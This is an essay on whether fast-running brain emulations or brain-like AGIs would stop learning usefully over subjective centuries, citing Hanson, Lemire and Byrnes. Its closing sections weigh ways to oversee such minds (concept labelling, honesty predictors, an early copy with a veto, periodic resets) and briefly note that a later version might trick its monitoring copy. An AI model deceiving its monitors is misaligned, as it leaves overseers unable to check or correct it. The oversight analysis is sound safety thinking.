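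Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, so one of them would need at least a decade to live through a thousand years. The higher speeds come from writers on brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of ems that typically run a thousand times faster than people. He estimates in the book's introduction that the em era might last only a year or two but seem like "several millennia" to its inhabitants. He puts the top speed at a million times human speed or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a factor of a million as an example in *Superintelligence*, where an emulation gets through a millennium of intellectual work in a working day.

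Very old minds would be expensive. Hanson expects the cost of running an em (a brain emulation) to rise in proportion to its speed, so one mind at a million times human speed would cost as much as a million minds at human speed. In a year, the million minds would together gain as much experience as the fast one, but each would be only a year older.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the rest of the world either. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would wait 19 subjective years for the result of a week-long laboratory test. It would wait 5,000 subjective years to find out whether a cancer had returned five years after surgery. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn mainly from books, videos and virtual environments, with a little practice in the real world at the end. That is plausible for subjects people already understand, and for mathematics, where a mind can check its own work.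 But a mind that spent a subjective century thinking about cancer at this speed would get only 37 days of new results from patients.

### Hanson's case for limited careers

Hanson doubts that a single em could keep working usefully for a thousand years. He estimates that people are most productive at age 40 to 50, and ems at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gives ems a useful career of "perhaps a subjective century", after which they would retire to a slower speed. In *The Age of Em*, they retire within a few subjective centuries. By either estimate, an em running at a thousand times human speed would retire within months of calendar time.

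Hanson's explanation is that when a complex system adapts to one environment, it becomes harder to adapt to another. Bodily decay can't be the reason, since an em has no body to age. His best example is software. A billing program might have separate parts for prices, taxes and invoices. If a new tax law forces the programmers to make matching changes in all three, anyone who later alters one part has to alter the others too. After a few hundred changes like this, almost any alteration breaks something, even though no stored bit of the program has decayed, and the company starts again from scratch.

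In Minds Almost Meeting's *Rot*, a podcast conversation, Hanson suggests that brains become inflexible in the same way, because learning keeps adding connections between the things a person knows until a new idea would require too many changes elsewhere. That would explain why people get worse at solving unfamiliar problems while their knowledge grows. Programmers can refactor, or tidy up, an ageing program, but Hanson says this works less well each time. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he was still arguing that large programs inevitably rot.

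Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anything beyond small tweaks, in which case nobody could tidy up an em in this way. A review by Bayesian Investor lists a related assumption as one of the book's most uncertain: that human-level intelligence will stay hard to understand for many subjective centuries. The assumption is also weaker for brain-like AGI than for ems, because the AGI's programmers would have written its learning algorithm and would understand how it learns, though not necessarily what it had learned.

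The figure of a century has little evidence behind it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes Hanson on the ages at which artists do their best work, which for painters are roughly 46 to 52 if they work by experiment and 24 to 34 if they start from a concept. But these painters had ageing bodies, so their peaks can't show when a mind without one would decline. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, argues that employers would copy unusually robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life, which makes ordinary human behaviour a poor guide to ems. Such people might keep learning for longer than average or become set in their ways sooner.

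### Why a mind made of software might not grow old

In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?* (2015), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputes the comparison with software. He points out that over 14,000 programmers have contributed to the core of the Linux operating system, which had grown to more than 20 million lines, and he considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. It stays manageable because it is modular. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, so nobody has to look at the rest. Lemire thinks the brain is modular too, since a stroke can take away someone's sight without affecting their ability to walk.

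In *Why Does Software Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. On this view, Linux has lasted because its core design still suits its task, and people start afresh when a task needs a different design. Programs that became unmanageable have mostly gone out of use, so old programs that still work well, such as Linux, are weak evidence of how often programs rot.

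We don't know whether brains are more like Linux or the billing program. In the mailing-list debate *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a defender of Hanson's view points out that nobody has shown that brains are more modular than typical software.

Lemire attributes human inflexibility to physical damage and economics, since someone who already makes a good living has little to gain from learning a new trade. Some human evidence suggests that old habits matter too. Surgeons trained in open operations got worse results with keyhole ones, and Go professionals over 27 gained less from the new programs than younger players did, even though physical damage should be slight at those ages. Dohare's networks got worse at learning although nothing in them had worn out, which supports Hanson. But the remedy was simple, so the loss may be easy to prevent in a system whose designers can change the learning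 algorithm.

Lemire expects an AI to keep learning almost forever and to be better than younger AIs at most things, though he adds that its gains would shrink unless its environment changed. A changing environment would therefore give Lemire's AI a reason to keep learning, whereas Hanson thinks it makes an old mind uncompetitive. Researchers could test these two views by giving old and young copies of the same system an unfamiliar subject and measuring how quickly each learned it.

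Gibson (2024) argues in *Synthesizing Methuselah* that an AGI with enough resources could in theory be ageless, unless its designers built in a shut-off point. Agelessness would remove one cause of human decline, but it doesn't answer Hanson's argument, because his ems don't age either.

Designers could also give a software mind a larger working memory. On The Jim Rutt Show, the host told Hanson that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, and that a mind able to hold a hundred might see connections that no person could. Hanson answered that people already extend their memories with written records and recordings. But a notebook doesn't let its owner compare a hundred ideas at once. If some concepts can be found only that way, a larger working memory would let even a mind that had stopped finding new concepts find more.

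Copying offers a way around inflexibility, though it doesn't prevent it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias who works with yeast returns to a frozen stock after 50 to 100 doublings, before the cells can change much. An em's employer could likewise return to a younger saved version and teach it what the older one had discovered. Human knowledge has grown for millennia in much this way, although hardly anyone has lived past a hundred. Hanson's limit therefore applies to how much one mind can experience and remain useful, but a civilisation of such minds could keep learning.

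### Which human limits would remain

| Cause of a human plateau | Would it affect a brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|
| Missing feedback | Yes, where results come from the outside world |
| Exhausted methods | Yes, until someone finds a better method |
| Fixed capacity | Yes, unless its designers enlarge it |
| Entrenched habits | Possibly, unless its designers can keep it flexible |
| Ageing | No, since owners can replace worn hardware |
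| Short lives | No, as long as someone keeps it running |
| Lost motivation | Not necessarily, since programmers design its drives |

Copying an AGI would help with some kinds of missing feedback. One therapist sees too few patients to tell whether a technique is slightly better or the results were luck, but two thousand copies treating one patient each could find out in a single course of therapy. They would still have to wait for the patients to recover, and copying wouldn't help if nobody recorded the right outcome.

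Memory storage is unlikely to run out first, since at the rate people seem to store memories, a thousand years would use only a tiny part of the brain's estimated capacity. Working memory and the number of steps a mind can think ahead are more likely limits, and may already be holding back Go professionals.

Motivation is the least certain entry. Ems would have human feelings, and Hanson suggests replacing a depressed em with a copy saved before the depression began. Programmers could give a brain-like AGI a strong drive to explore, but if they rewarded it mainly for finishing familiar work, it might have as little reason to learn something new as Lemire's comfortable professional.

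### Reading a mind that keeps learning

Byrnes worries that people won't understand the concepts such a system invents. Its thoughts would be patterns of activity in a huge model of the world, and many would involve ideas for which people have no words. He compares interpreting them to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a printout of the connections in his brain during the game.

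How serious the problem becomes depends on whether the number of concepts in a mind levels off. Suppose inspectors label all 100,000 concepts in a mind with thirty subjective years of experience. The mind then runs at a thousand times human speed for one calendar year. The table shows what share of its concepts would have a label at the end of that year, depending on how the number of concepts grows.

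| Growth after the inspection | Concepts a year later | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off after another 10,000 | 110,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 more with each doubling of experience | 151,000 | 66% |
| As fast as the word forms a talker meets | 724,000 | 14% |
| 1,000 more every subjective year | 1.1 million | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on a curve nobody has measured. If the number of concepts levels off near the human stock, people could hope to recognise most of them, and an early inspection would stay useful. If the number keeps growing, the inspection would soon be out of date. Counting only new concepts also understates the problem, because old ones can change. Lemire once had his own method for checking whether a number is divisible by seven, but he learned a better one while teaching his son and can now barely remember the first. An inspector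 could not have learned anything about the new method from a label on the old one.

New concepts may still be teachable, especially if they are built from familiar ideas. Four grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's. If an expert needed an hour to learn each concept, 500 people working 2,000 hours each could between them learn the million new ones in the last row of the table in a year. But none of them would understand the whole, and an hour may be far too little for a concept that depends on hundreds of others. Students learn in a few years what took mathematicians centuries to discover, but only because generations of teachers have worked out a good order in which to explain it.

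People may not need to understand every concept an AGI learns. A reader of Byrnes's work pointed out, and Byrnes agreed, that the parts of Carlsen's brain that produce his drives still guide him even though they don't understand chess. By analogy, programmers could train part of an AGI to predict things that people understand, such as whether a plan involves lying. These predictions would have to stay accurate for plans that use concepts the AGI learned after training began. Continued training might keep them accurate if someone could still tell which plans were honest.

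Byrnes also considers keeping an early copy of the system and letting it veto some of the later version's actions. The early copy would think much faster than any human inspector and share most of the later version's concepts. But he points out that the later version might trick the early copy, or might have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back.

A simpler option is to limit how old any one mind gets. If its owners went back to running the inspected copy every subjective century, which is every 37 days at this speed, inspectors would never face more than 200,000 concepts, half of them already labelled, even in the fastest-growing case. Each fresh copy would have to learn its predecessor's discoveries from a record. If the owners required that record to consist of ordinary written explanations, people could read it too.
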